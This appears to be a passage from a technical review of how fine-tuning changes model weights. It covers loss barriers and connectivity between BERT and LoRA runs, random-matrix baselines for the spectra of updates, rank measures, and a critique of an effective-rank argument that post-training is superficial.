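Averaging can work even when the updates are less alike. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, 72 times on ImageNet with different learning rates, training lengths and other settings. Averaging two of these models helped more when the angle between their updates was larger. The average of all 72 models reached 79.97% accuracy, slightly below the best single model at 80.38%. Adding models to the average one at a time, and keeping only those that did not lower accuracy on held-out data, produced a five-model average with 81.03% accuracy. There were barriers between some fine-tunes, mainly those with high learning rates. Gains on text were smaller with the language model BERT, where selective averaging improved two of four classification tasks, by 0.7 and 0.5 points, and left the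 other two unchanged.

A low barrier is further evidence that two runs from a common base still have their units in the same order, so one can compare their updates entry by entry. This comparison can be valid even when there is a barrier, as it is for a set of BERT models.

### BERT models with similar accuracy and different generalisation

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the classifier added on top. All 100 models had between 83.6% and 84.8% accuracy on held-out MNLI examples, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

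McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set built to detect shortcuts. One shortcut, called lexical overlap, is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. A model that uses it would label "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor." On the examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the simplest type, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

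Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used the same 100 models to test whether runs that generalise differently are also separate in weight space. For each pair, they evaluated 11 equally spaced points on the line connecting the two models, including the endpoints, on 512 MNLI examples. They then calculated the line's convexity gap, the largest barrier between any two points on it. This can reveal a hump that the ordinary barrier misses. If the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50, the barrier between the ends is zero, but the barrier between the two low points is 0.15.

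Clustering the models by convexity gap gave a group of 12 and a group of 88. Models within a group were generally well connected, and there were often barriers between the groups:

| Average accuracy | Smaller group (12 models) | Larger group (88 models) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| HANS, lexical-overlap shortcut fails | 9.6% | 30.1% |

The smaller group behaved as if it ignored word order. The larger group was more sensitive to sentence structure, which made it more likely to wrongly accept a complete clause from the first sentence as true, for example concluding from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Each group did better on one kind of problem, so general quality does not fully explain the split.

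HANS scores match connectivity less closely than *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) suggests. It summarises this result by saying that dividing the models by their HANS score is essentially equivalent to dividing them by connectivity. But the larger group's scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, and if they are roughly normal, eight or nine of its models score below the best model in the smaller group. The group sizes, means and standard deviations imply that group membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in the lexical-overlap scores, so most of the variation McCoy and colleagues found is between models in the same group.

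Juneja and colleagues also tried to align the models' units using the methods of *Git Re-Basin*, and the best match they found left every unit in place. The two groups therefore appear to order their units the same way despite the barrier, so one can compare their updates directly. The plain distance between models, which equals the distance between their updates, also separated the groups clearly. Only the seed differs between the runs, so this separation counts as optimisation noise, even though it reflects a real difference in how the models answer.

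Longer training probably wouldn't have merged such groups. Juneja and colleagues followed 100 BERT models during fine-tuning on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to recognise duplicate questions. Models near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger group, but those well inside either group moved further in. However, the groups on this task differed more clearly in ordinary validation scores than on the diagnostic set, so it is less certain that they represent different strategies.

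Other results suggest that the pattern is less general. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one model out of 48 accounted for all the large gaps. It scored highest on unfamiliar sentences, but a single model is weak evidence for a group. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, had gaps of similar size on MNLI but no clear groups. The groups in BERT also largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the new classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole model. This suggests that the classifier's random initial weights help cause the split, although two-stage training also changes the early updates in other ways.

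### Tests on newer language models

Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) perturbed fine-tuning runs at different times, starting from several pretraining checkpoints of MultiBERTs, a set of retrained BERT models. Earlier perturbations led to larger barriers, as Frankle and colleagues' results would suggest. But on two language tasks, QNLI and RTE, the final checkpoint (2 million steps) gave larger barriers than much earlier ones. Tests on decoder-only models, the type behind current chatbots, also showed that longer pretraining can reduce stability.

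Two very different training methods can give connected models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients, with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. The updates differed in geometry, but there was no significant barrier in average accuracy at the three points tested between the two fine-tuned models. This is a coarser test than Juneja and colleagues' because accuracy can stay constant while the loss rises, and because good accuracy on the training tasks is weak evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar inputs.

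*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested for a particular behaviour instead of general accuracy. One experiment used 11 models and three languages, and compared two trained states for each language. One state was trained on correct answers, and the other was trained to imitate the model's responses when instructed to use that language. Halfway between the two states, the model still followed the trained behaviour at least 86% of the time in all 33 model-language pairs. Moving the same distance in a random direction preserved the behaviour in none of them. Training the same behaviour in two different ways can therefore lead to connected states, and the size of the step does not explain the connection here.

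Repeatedly fine-tuning one base model also misses the variation between base models. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) varied both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, and found that the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. The fine-tuning seed can still have a sizeable effect. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the accuracy of fine-tuned language models on RTE had a variance of 18.22 over five seeds (a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points).

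### What a low barrier leaves open

Whether there is a barrier depends on the dataset and the measure. Along the straight lines between Juneja and colleagues' two groups, the MNLI loss had a barrier but the HANS loss did not. They also found curved paths between the groups on which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant but the HANS loss rose. The choice between loss and accuracy matters too. Ito and colleagues' wide networks kept their accuracy when averaged but became less confident. In language models, some abilities can tolerate larger weight changes than others. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Mistral's safety behaviour tolerates much smaller changes than its basic capabilities do, while in Llama and Qwen the two tolerate about the same.

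A low barrier also needs to be compared with a null baseline of random changes of the same size, because some networks stay accurate under almost any such change. Kiss and colleagues moved the weights of wide ResNet-20 classifiers in random directions, up to the distance to another trained and aligned network. Accuracy barely changed along the way, and dropped sharply only on lines five times as long. For these networks, a flat path alone is poor evidence that two runs learned something in common. But when Altaf added random updates to Qwen3-0.6B, they destroyed most of its mathematical ability, so the baseline has to come from the model under study.

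Two models can have a loss barrier of exactly zero between them and still compute different functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses that networks along low-loss paths generally make different predictions on test data, unlike networks related by a parameter symmetry. For example, suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has base weights (0, 0), and is trained only on the input (1, 1) with target 2. The updates (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit this example exactly, as does every point between them, so the barrier is zero. But on the input (1, 0), the first model outputs 2 and the second outputs 0. The updates are perpendicular, so their cosine is also zero.

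In this example, only the part of each update along (1, 1) affects the training loss, and that part is the same in both. The line between the models runs along (−2, 2), so this shared part stays constant along it. For any two updates from a common base, the line between the models follows ΔW_B − ΔW_A, so whatever the updates share cancels. If a singular direction appears with equal strength in both runs, it keeps that strength along the whole line, and the barrier would be the same whether that direction carried everything the model learned or had no effect.

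## The spectrum of an update compared with a random matrix

Anything two updates share cancels when one model's weights are subtracted from the other's, so evidence for a shared direction has to come from the updates themselves. The first thing to check is whether the direction is stronger than the top direction of pure noise, whose strength random matrix theory can predict.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

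Fill an m×n matrix with independent random numbers that have mean 0 and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, the histogram of its singular values has nearly the same shape in every draw. Marchenko and Pastur published the formula for this shape in 1967, and Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compare it with the weights of trained language models. For m ≤ n, the density at a singular value ν is

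p(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π m s² ν)

between the lower edge ν₋ = s(√n − √m) and the upper edge ν₊ = s(√n + √m), and zero outside them. For a square matrix, the lower edge is zero and the curve is a quarter of an ellipse, highest near zero and falling to nothing at 2s√n.

The upper edge is about s(√m + √n). Multiplying the matrix by a fixed input of length 1 gives m independent outputs of typical size s, so the output vector has length about s√m. The top singular direction is the input of length 1 that gives the longest output for this particular matrix, and choosing it from n dimensions adds about s√n.

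The edge also gives the stable rank of noise. The energy of the matrix is about mns², and dividing it by the squared upper edge cancels s:

stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)²

An 896×896 matrix of pure noise has a stable rank of 896/4 = 224, so its top direction holds 1/224, or 0.45%, of the energy, four times the average share of 1/896. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the updates to the query matrices, which have this shape, had an average stable rank of about 29. At equal energy, a matrix with stable rank 29 has a top singular value √(224/29) ≈ 2.8 times that of noise.

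The stable rank expected from noise depends on the shape of the matrix. It is 25% of the maximum rank for a square matrix, but 53% for the 128×896 key and value matrices of the same model. A stable rank at 25% of the maximum would therefore be consistent with noise in a query update, but would indicate a clearly concentrated spectrum in a value update.

### A planted direction in noise

Suppose an update is the sum of one learned piece θuvᵀ and a square matrix of independent noise. Measuring strengths in units of s√n puts the noise edge at 2. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that adding such a piece moves the largest singular values only if its strength exceeds a threshold, which is θ = 1 for square Gaussian noise. Above the threshold, the top singular value is θ + 1/θ, and the squared cosine between each top singular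 vector and the corresponding vector u or v is 1 − 1/θ². Below it, the top singular value stays at the edge, and the top singular vectors are almost perpendicular to u and v.

| Planted strength θ | Top singular value | Height above the noise edge | Squared cosine with the planted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 8% | 0.56 |
| √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.31 | 15% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 25% | 0.75 |
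| 3 | 3.33 | 67% | 0.89 |

A planted direction at twice the detection threshold therefore produces a singular value only 25% above the noise edge, but the corresponding singular vector still mostly aligns with the planted direction. A planted direction with θ = 1.5 is detectable even though it is weaker than the strongest direction of the noise.

The last column also predicts how well two runs should agree. If both contain the same piece with θ = 2 and their noise is independent, each run's top output direction has a cosine of √0.75 with the planted direction, plus a random remainder. The two remainders are almost perpendicular in 896 dimensions, so the top directions of the two runs have a cosine of √0.75 × √0.75 = 0.75. Subspace overlap averages squared cosines, so for k = 1 it would be 0.56.

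The cosine between the two complete updates would be far lower, about 4/900 or 0.004, because the planted piece has energy 4 in these units and the noise has energy 896. Two updates can therefore share a top direction even if they look unrelated entry by entry.

### Where to put the cutoff

Parallel analysis finds the noise level by simulation. The psychologist John Horn proposed it in 1965 for deciding how many factors to keep in a factor analysis. To apply it to an update, one draws many random matrices of the same shape and energy, then keeps the update's singular values, from the largest down, until one does not exceed the value at the same position in the random matrices. This requires no formula for the noise level and works for small matrices, where the theory is only approximate.

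Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, set the cutoff for a different purpose, which is to recover the learned matrix as accurately as possible. The calculation for the square case is short. Dropping the top piece leaves a squared error of θ². Keeping it leaves

θ² + ν² − 2θν(1 − 1/θ²) = 2 + 3/θ², with ν = θ + 1/θ

because the kept piece is too large and points slightly the wrong way. Keeping it is better when θ² > 2 + 3/θ², which means θ > √3. The matching singular value is √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3 ≈ 2.31, or 15% above the edge. A piece with θ = 1.5 is detectable, but its estimate is so distorted that leaving it out gives a smaller error. For other shapes, with β = m/n, the cutoff is

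√(2(β + 1) + 8β / ((β + 1) + √(β² + 14β + 1)))

again in units of s√n. For a 128×896 matrix it is 1.64, against an edge of 1.38. Gavish and Donoho conclude that the popular practice of cutting close to the edge is inadmissible for large matrices, meaning that another cutoff never does worse and sometimes does better.

Their formula needs the noise level s, which is unknown for a real update. Computing s from the update's total energy counts the learned part as noise, so it sets the cutoff too high. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) instead fitted the Marchenko–Pastur curve to the bulk of small singular values in image classifiers. They then shrank the large singular values to undo the inflation from θ to θ + 1/θ.

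### Why optimiser noise does not fit the model

These cutoffs all assume that the noise is independent from entry to entry and equally large everywhere, but the seed-dependent part of an update meets neither condition. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal at its output, so entries in the same column share a coordinate of x and entries in the same row share a coordinate of δ. Changing the sample or order of the data changes a sum of these products, so the resulting noise is larger along the directions in which inputs and error signals vary most.

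Unequal variation in the inputs can push a singular value above the random-matrix edge even when the matrix contains nothing learned. Suppose the entries of the random matrix remain independent, but those in one column are three times as large, as if the inputs varied three times as much along that coordinate. The top singular value is then 3.18, which is 59% above the edge of 2. The top input direction has a squared cosine of 0.875 with the enlarged coordinate, so it recurs in every draw, while the output direction is new each time.

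An analyst who compared this matrix with Marchenko–Pastur noise would find a strong direction, and comparing input directions across seeds would show that it recurs. Both findings would be correct, but neither would be evidence of learning from the content of the data.

Real layers have such favoured inputs. Staats and colleagues compared the input directions of trained weight matrices with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs. In BERT, Pythia and Llama models, the two aligned closely for many singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur range, but hardly at all for those inside it. They interpret this as learned structure. In an update, however, the same alignment could come from repeated learning or from noise shaped by the inputs.

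A second difficulty is that the singular values of a trained matrix may not divide cleanly into a noisy bulk and a few outliers. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, build on earlier findings that the squared singular values of well-trained weight matrices follow a power law, with a long tail instead of a sharp edge. These findings are about full weight matrices, but the spectra of updates also have long tails.

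### Five rank measures applied to the same updates

In a single-author preprint, Altaf compares several summaries of the spectrum with their values for noise. He or she fine-tunes all the attention and feed-forward weights of two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: 10,000 instruction examples, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each shuffled. All the main runs use the same optimiser settings and nearly the same number of tokens. The noise baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the model. Its stable rank matches the formula above to within 0.01 for every matrix shape in Qwen.

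Five measures estimate how many directions an update uses. They can disagree, for example on a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1. The table gives each measure for this matrix, then Altaf's averages for Qwen as a share of the maximum rank. Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the energy.

| Measure | Definition | Example, out of 100 | Instruction update | Shuffled-words update | Noise |
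|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the top one | 100 | 97.3% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1 | 88 | 81.6% | 74.5% | 92.8% |
| Energy rank | Directions needed to hold 90% of the energy | 81 | 54.1% | 44.0% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …) | 3.9 | 38.1% | 20.2% | 75.4% |
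| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 2.0 | 9.7% | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The instruction update has 97% of full rank by the threshold count, which makes it almost indistinguishable from noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The measures disagree because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The weak directions dominate the count, while the top direction alone sets the stable rank. The count also depends on an arbitrary threshold, and changing the threshold to 10% of the top singular value puts the update's count 18% below that of noise instead of 2%.

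The top direction of the instruction update holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise. Removing the top direction from both matrices still leaves a stable rank of 12.6% for the update and 44.0% for noise, so one outlier does not explain the gap. The SmolLM2 updates are even more concentrated. For ordinary text, their stable rank is 10 to 17 times lower than that of noise. On average, updates are also more concentrated than the pretrained weights they modify, whose stable rank is 17.8% in Qwen and 14.0% in SmolLM2.

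The spectrum does not identify what the model learned. In Qwen, the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates have stable ranks of 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4%, and repeating a run with another seed and data sample changes the value by at most 0.14 percentage points. In SmolLM2, the differences between datasets exceed the variation between repeats, but instructions (2.5%) fall between Wikipedia (2.0%) and code (3.4%). Stable rank also depends on the amount of training. When Altaf trained on code for about as many steps as on instructions, the code update's stable rank rose from 9.4% to 11.4% in Qwen and from 3.4% to 4.2% in SmolLM2. Repeated runs have nearly identical spectra, but their leading directions, which the spectrum does not record, only partly overlap.

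The shuffled text gives the most concentrated updates in both models, with 9% of the energy in a single direction in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. A model can learn little from text in random order beyond how often each word occurs, and it predicts such text badly, with a training loss of 5.4 compared with 2.2 for ordinary Wikipedia text. If concentration measured how much a model had learned, the shuffled text should have given less concentrated updates than ordinary text.

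Altaf tested one explanation, that the top direction mainly makes frequent tokens more likely. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the average correlation between the top output direction's effect on a token's score and the token's log frequency was 0.33 after fine-tuning on shuffled text, 0.25 on instructions and 0.19 on code. A push towards frequent tokens is therefore common in fine-tuning and does not account for the difference. The result remains unexplained, and each model had only one shuffled run.

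The same few strong directions and long tail appear in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold count is between 91% and 99% for all of them, while their stable rank is 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Depending on the pair, an average of 22 to 243 singular values per matrix exceed the largest that noise of equal size would have, although rounding accounts for much of the tail in three of the smallest updates. The updates that produced specialised code and mathematics models are more concentrated than the instruction-tuning update to the same base in one comparison and less concentrated in two.

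### Does an unchanged effective rank mean superficial training?

*Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses effective rank to argue that post-training is superficial, meaning that it mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that complete weight matrices in Llama and Qwen3 models had almost the same effective rank before and after post-training. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the key matrix of layer 4 had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They infer that post-training largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights.

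The inference fails because effective rank depends only on singular values. Multiplying W by an arbitrary rotation leaves every singular value unchanged, even though the layer's output points in different directions and the model would probably stop working. The measure also responds weakly to any small update, because adding ΔW to W changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of ΔW, so the large ones barely change.

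The random updates that ruined Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on school mathematics also changed its effective rank very little. Altaf scaled each one to the size of the real post-training update of the same matrix:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base + Gaussian update (two draws) | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base + real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
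| Instruction-tuned model | 64.5% | 0.13% |

In seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, neither the real update nor a random one changed the effective rank by more than 0.5%. The real updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones, which is a sign of structure, but one that is visible only by comparison with the random baseline. Since random updates also leave the effective rank almost unchanged, an unchanged effective rank cannot settle whether post-training is superficial.

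The third row of the table is the most useful for studying directions, because its update has exactly the same singular values as the real one and differs only in its directions. Every rank measure therefore gives both updates the same score. The base and instruction-tuned models answered in different prompt formats, which complicates the comparison. With the base model's prompt, the real update scored only 19.9%, largely because its long answers often hit the length limit. Among answers that finished, 42% were right with the real update and 7–8% with the random ones.

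Wu and colleagues also used the effective rank of ΔW in an editing method, Timber. It keeps that many of the top singular directions and weakens or removes the rest. They report that it raises the average score on five benchmarks by 0.38 to 1.71 points across seven models. But the effective rank of an update is close to its value for noise, so Timber keeps most directions. In Qwen3-0.6B, it leaves 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy unchanged.

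For that model, Wu and colleagues report their largest gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%. Altaf found changes of less than one point on the same questions, with intervals of about three points either way. His results exclude a gain of five points under his settings, but not a gain of one or two. His prompts and length limit differed from those Wu and colleagues used.

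The edit had no measurable effect on GSM8K, whereas shrinking the whole update to about 75% of its size raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Wu and colleagues had found that uniform shrinking soon does harm, but they used a different model, Llama-3.2-1B, and other tests. Altaf's uniform shrinking also seemed to lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, by 3.1 points, though the interval includes zero. Neither set of results shows that effective rank separates an update's useful directions from its useless ones.

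### What the weak directions contain

Singular values inside the noise range can still contain signal. A planted component below the detection threshold still affects the layer's output, and many such components can have a significant combined effect even though none of them is visible in the singular vectors.

Singular vectors that look random can still carry learned information. In 2022 experiments, Staats and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels deliberately shuffled, so that the networks had to memorise wrong answers. Removing the smallest singular values did not hurt performance, and the networks relied on the largest ones to classify new images. The memorised labels depended mainly on intermediate singular values, whose singular vectors a statistical test could not distinguish from random ones.

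In the group's 2024 paper, Staats and colleagues argue that the smallest singular values also matter in transformers. They divided the singular values of BERT's weight matrices into tenths and removed one tenth at a time. Removing the smallest tenth from a model already fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions sharply reduced accuracy, but removing it before fine-tuning left accuracy within the variation between seeds. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the directions with the smallest singular values. However, only the second procedure let the model adjust to the removal during fine-tuning, which could explain part of the difference.

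A weak direction of W can also be a strong direction of ΔW. Suppose W has singular values 10 and 0.1, and fine-tuning raises the second to 0.5. The update's only nonzero singular value is 0.4, in that same direction. The direction is still the weakest in the fine-tuned matrix, so removing the smallest singular value deletes the whole update. The BERT result is therefore compatible with the view that the top directions of an update matter most.

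Work on compressing updates tests ΔW directly. According to Altaf's summary, *Delta-CoMe* (2024) found that keeping only the top singular directions hurts performance, so it stores the weaker ones too, with fewer bits. *BitDelta* (2024) keeps only the sign of each entry and one scale per matrix. This loses little performance, and the resulting matrix is usually far from low rank. Altaf's own edits of Qwen3-0.6B also suggest that the weaker directions have some value. Removing the weakest, which held 1.1% of the energy, made no measurable difference on 300 GSM8K problems. But removing everything beyond the stable-rank cutoff, which held 59% of the energy, lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.3%, partly because more answers ended without a result.

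Other studies find that an update's size or effect is concentrated in a few directions. Liu, Wu and colleagues observe in *LoRE-Merging* that updates often have a few dominant singular values, and use this to merge models through low-rank estimates. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Spectral Surgery* that a few singular directions in trained LoRA adapters account for most of the effect on the task, while many of the others are neutral or harmful.

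The spectrum of a LoRA update, however, should be compared with that of a product of two random matrices with the same shapes as B and A, rather than with the Marchenko–Pastur baseline. An adapter of rank 16 has a stable rank of at most 16 whatever it learns, so it would look highly concentrated next to a full random matrix even if B and A were both pure noise.

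## Two seeds of the same LoRA run

Two LoRA adapters trained on the same data with different seeds can have almost perpendicular updates and still give nearly the same outputs. Most of the difference comes from the matrix A, which starts with different random values for each seed.

### Why the factors mislead

Many pairs of LoRA factors give the same update, since for any invertible r×r matrix C,

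(BC)(C⁻¹A) = B(CC⁻¹)A = BA

Suppose A has rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1/4. Then C⁻¹A has rows (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and BC is B with its first column multiplied by 4 and its second divided by 4. The update is unchanged, but the cosine between the old and new A is only 0.55, and A's strongest input direction has moved from the first coordinate to the second. The rows still span the same plane, so we can safely compare the row space of A but not its individual singular directions.

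Comparing products takes little compute even for large matrices. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) computes the inner product of two updates as the trace of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ). Both brackets are r×r matrices, so at rank 16 each has 256 entries, compared with 589,824 for a full 768×768 update.

### What the first training step fixes

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, and set the constant that multiplies BA to 1. The gradient is then GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. Since B starts at zero, A's gradient is zero too, and the first step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes only B:

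B = −ηGAᵀ, so ΔW = BA = −ηGAᵀA

Full fine-tuning would take the step −ηG, while LoRA takes the step −ηGAᵀA. The columns of ΔW are combinations of the columns of G, so the output directions come from the gradient, which is similar in every run on the same data. The rows of ΔW are combinations of the rows of A, so the input directions all lie in a random r-dimensional space determined by the seed.

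When r is much smaller than the number of inputs n, the rows of A are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so AᵀA acts almost like a projection onto their span. Projecting onto a random r-dimensional space keeps about r/n of the gradient's squared length, so the cosine between ΔW and −G is about √(r/n). Two seeds share G, but the parts of their updates perpendicular to G are unrelated, so the cosine between the updates should be about √(r/n) × √(r/n) = r/n. If a single direction dominates G, the top input directions of the two updates also have an expected cosine of about r/n. The expected overlap between the two row spaces is also about r/n.

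With Adam, the first step moves every entry of B by about the learning rate, which distorts the output directions somewhat. A's gradient is still zero, so the input directions stay in the row space of A.

A small example shows why such updates can have the same effect. Suppose a layer has four inputs and one output, the training input is x = (1, 1, 1, 1), and the gradient is G = (−1, −1, −1, −1), so the output needs to rise. Let r = 1 and η = 0.1. If one seed gives A = (1, 1, 0, 0), then B = 0.2 and ΔW = (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0). If another gives A = (0, 0, 1, 1), then ΔW = (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2). These updates are perpendicular, but both raise the output for x by 0.4. Their average, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), also raises it by 0.4 and is the same step full fine-tuning would take. But on the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the first adapter raises the output by 0.4 and the second leaves it unchanged.

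### Two seeds on Qwen3-4B

Nikolich and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices of the language model Qwen3-4B, using mathematics solutions written by a larger model as training data. They used two seeds and three learning rates, from 5×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁵. With the same loss, the cosine similarity between the two seeds' updates was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest.

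The top output directions had a cosine of 0.99 across seeds, but the top input directions had a cosine of only 0.07. Two rank-one updates with these directions would have a cosine of 0.99 × 0.07 ≈ 0.07, which matches the cosine between the complete updates at the lowest learning rate. Almost all the disagreement is therefore in the input directions, as the first-step calculation predicts.

The measured cosine of 0.07 is more than five times the predicted r/n, which is at most 0.0125 because Qwen3-4B's attention matrices have 2,560 or 4,096 inputs. The prediction is probably too low because the calculation holds A fixed. In training, A receives the gradient BᵀG once B is no longer zero, and its rows start to move towards the input directions of G, which both runs share.

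A higher learning rate moves A further. With Adam, an entry changes by at most about the learning rate per step, so 1,000 steps at 5×10⁻⁷ can move it by at most about 0.0005. Entries of A commonly start at around 0.01 in matrices this wide. At 5×10⁻⁵, the limit is about 0.05, several times the starting size, which would explain why the two seeds' updates are more alike at this rate.

The seeds agreed less closely below the top direction. The median principal angle between their top eight directions, apparently measured on the output side, was 26°, compared with 76° for unrelated runs. There was no loss barrier between the seeds, and the loss rose by only 0.004 at the midpoint.

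### Different losses with the same seed

Nikolich and colleagues' main experiment compared losses at a single seed, so all the adapters started with the same A. Three of the losses differ in how they use incorrect solutions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on every solution, RFT keeps only the correct ones, and RIFT weights each solution by whether it is correct. The updates from these three losses had cosines of 0.967 to 0.977 with each other, so changing the seed rotated the update far more than switching among them.

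The runs with the three losses share the same A, which raises the similarity between them, while the two seeds have different A's, which lowers theirs. The similarities therefore don't show that two runs of one loss learn different things while three losses learn the same thing. Looking at the two sides separately gives a clearer picture. The table also includes DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

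| Updates compared | Cosine of top output directions | Cosine of top input directions |
|---|---|---|
| Same loss, two seeds | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| SFT, RFT and RIFT, one seed | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DFT and these three, one seed | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 |
| DPO and these three, one seed | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 |

On the output side, changing the seed makes less difference than changing the loss. The input side needs a different random baseline when adapters share A. If A hardly moves, all the input directions lie in the same 32-dimensional space, where two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.14, compared with about 0.016 in the full 2,560 dimensions. DPO's cosines of 0.66–0.70 are well above 0.14, so the shared A does not fully explain them. The layer's inputs may vary so much along a few directions that almost any loss would favour them.

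The complete DPO update had a cosine of about 0.06 with the SFT, RFT and RIFT updates. This is as low as the cosine between two seeds of one loss, but here random starting values cannot be the reason, though other differences in training might be. DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller, because higher rates made it diverge, and trained on about 1,800 pairs instead of 75,000 solutions. Its update was about 13 times smaller. Within a single loss, changing the learning rate tenfold gave updates with a cosine of about 0.55, so the learning rate probably explains some of DPO's difference but not all.

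Nikolich and colleagues also report a barrier between RIFT and DPO, with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 along the path. These values do not establish a barrier in the usual sense. They rise steadily to the DPO endpoint, and because RIFT's own loss is 2.25, the loss of 7.06 is above the straight line between the two endpoint losses only if it occurs less than about three quarters of the way to DPO.

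The loss is also a poor measure of DPO because it measures how well the model predicts the final answer immediately after the question, which penalises a model that writes out long reasoning first. DPO had the worst loss but answered 93.5% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 87–88% for the three methods with similar losses. The model scored 94.0% before this training, so DPO's small update mostly preserved its accuracy, while the other methods reduced it.

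### How large the agreement is in other models

*LoRA* contains an early comparison of seeds. Hu and colleagues trained two rank-64 adapters on GPT-3 with different seeds and measured the subspace overlap between the singular directions of their A matrices. The runs shared more directions in the query matrix than in the value matrix. Two random Gaussian matrices, used as a baseline, shared no directions.

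This baseline suits a test of recurrence because two independent initialisations of A would also have almost nothing in common, so the directions the two runs share must come from training. But the singular directions of A alone depend on how the update is factored into B and A, and the comparison does not show whether other training data would have produced the same directions.

Kawamoto and colleagues compared the full product of the two LoRA matrices across runs. They trained adapters three times for each combination of seven CLIP models and eight image-classification datasets. The products from two runs of the same model on the same dataset had a mean cosine of 0.424, well above the 0 of perpendicular updates.

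| Adapters | r/n | Cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, lowest learning rate | 0.008–0.013 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B, highest learning rate | 0.008–0.013 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-Omni, trained to predict brain responses | 0.004–0.008 | 0.026 |
| CLIP, image classification | 0.021 | 0.424 |

All these cosines are above r/n, which is the expected cosine when both runs receive the same gradient and A stays fixed. If the runs received unrelated gradients, the expected cosine would be zero. Two runs can therefore have a cosine as low as r/n even if they learned exactly the same thing.

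Kawamoto and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a positive cosine between the updates from two runs. In idealised continuous training with a fixed gradient G, every adapter's update gets a positive component along −G, whatever its initial A. The average of the updates, each scaled to length 1, is therefore not zero, and the expected cosine between two runs equals the squared length of this average. The argument does not predict how large the cosine should be, and it does not guarantee a positive cosine for adapters trained with Adam.

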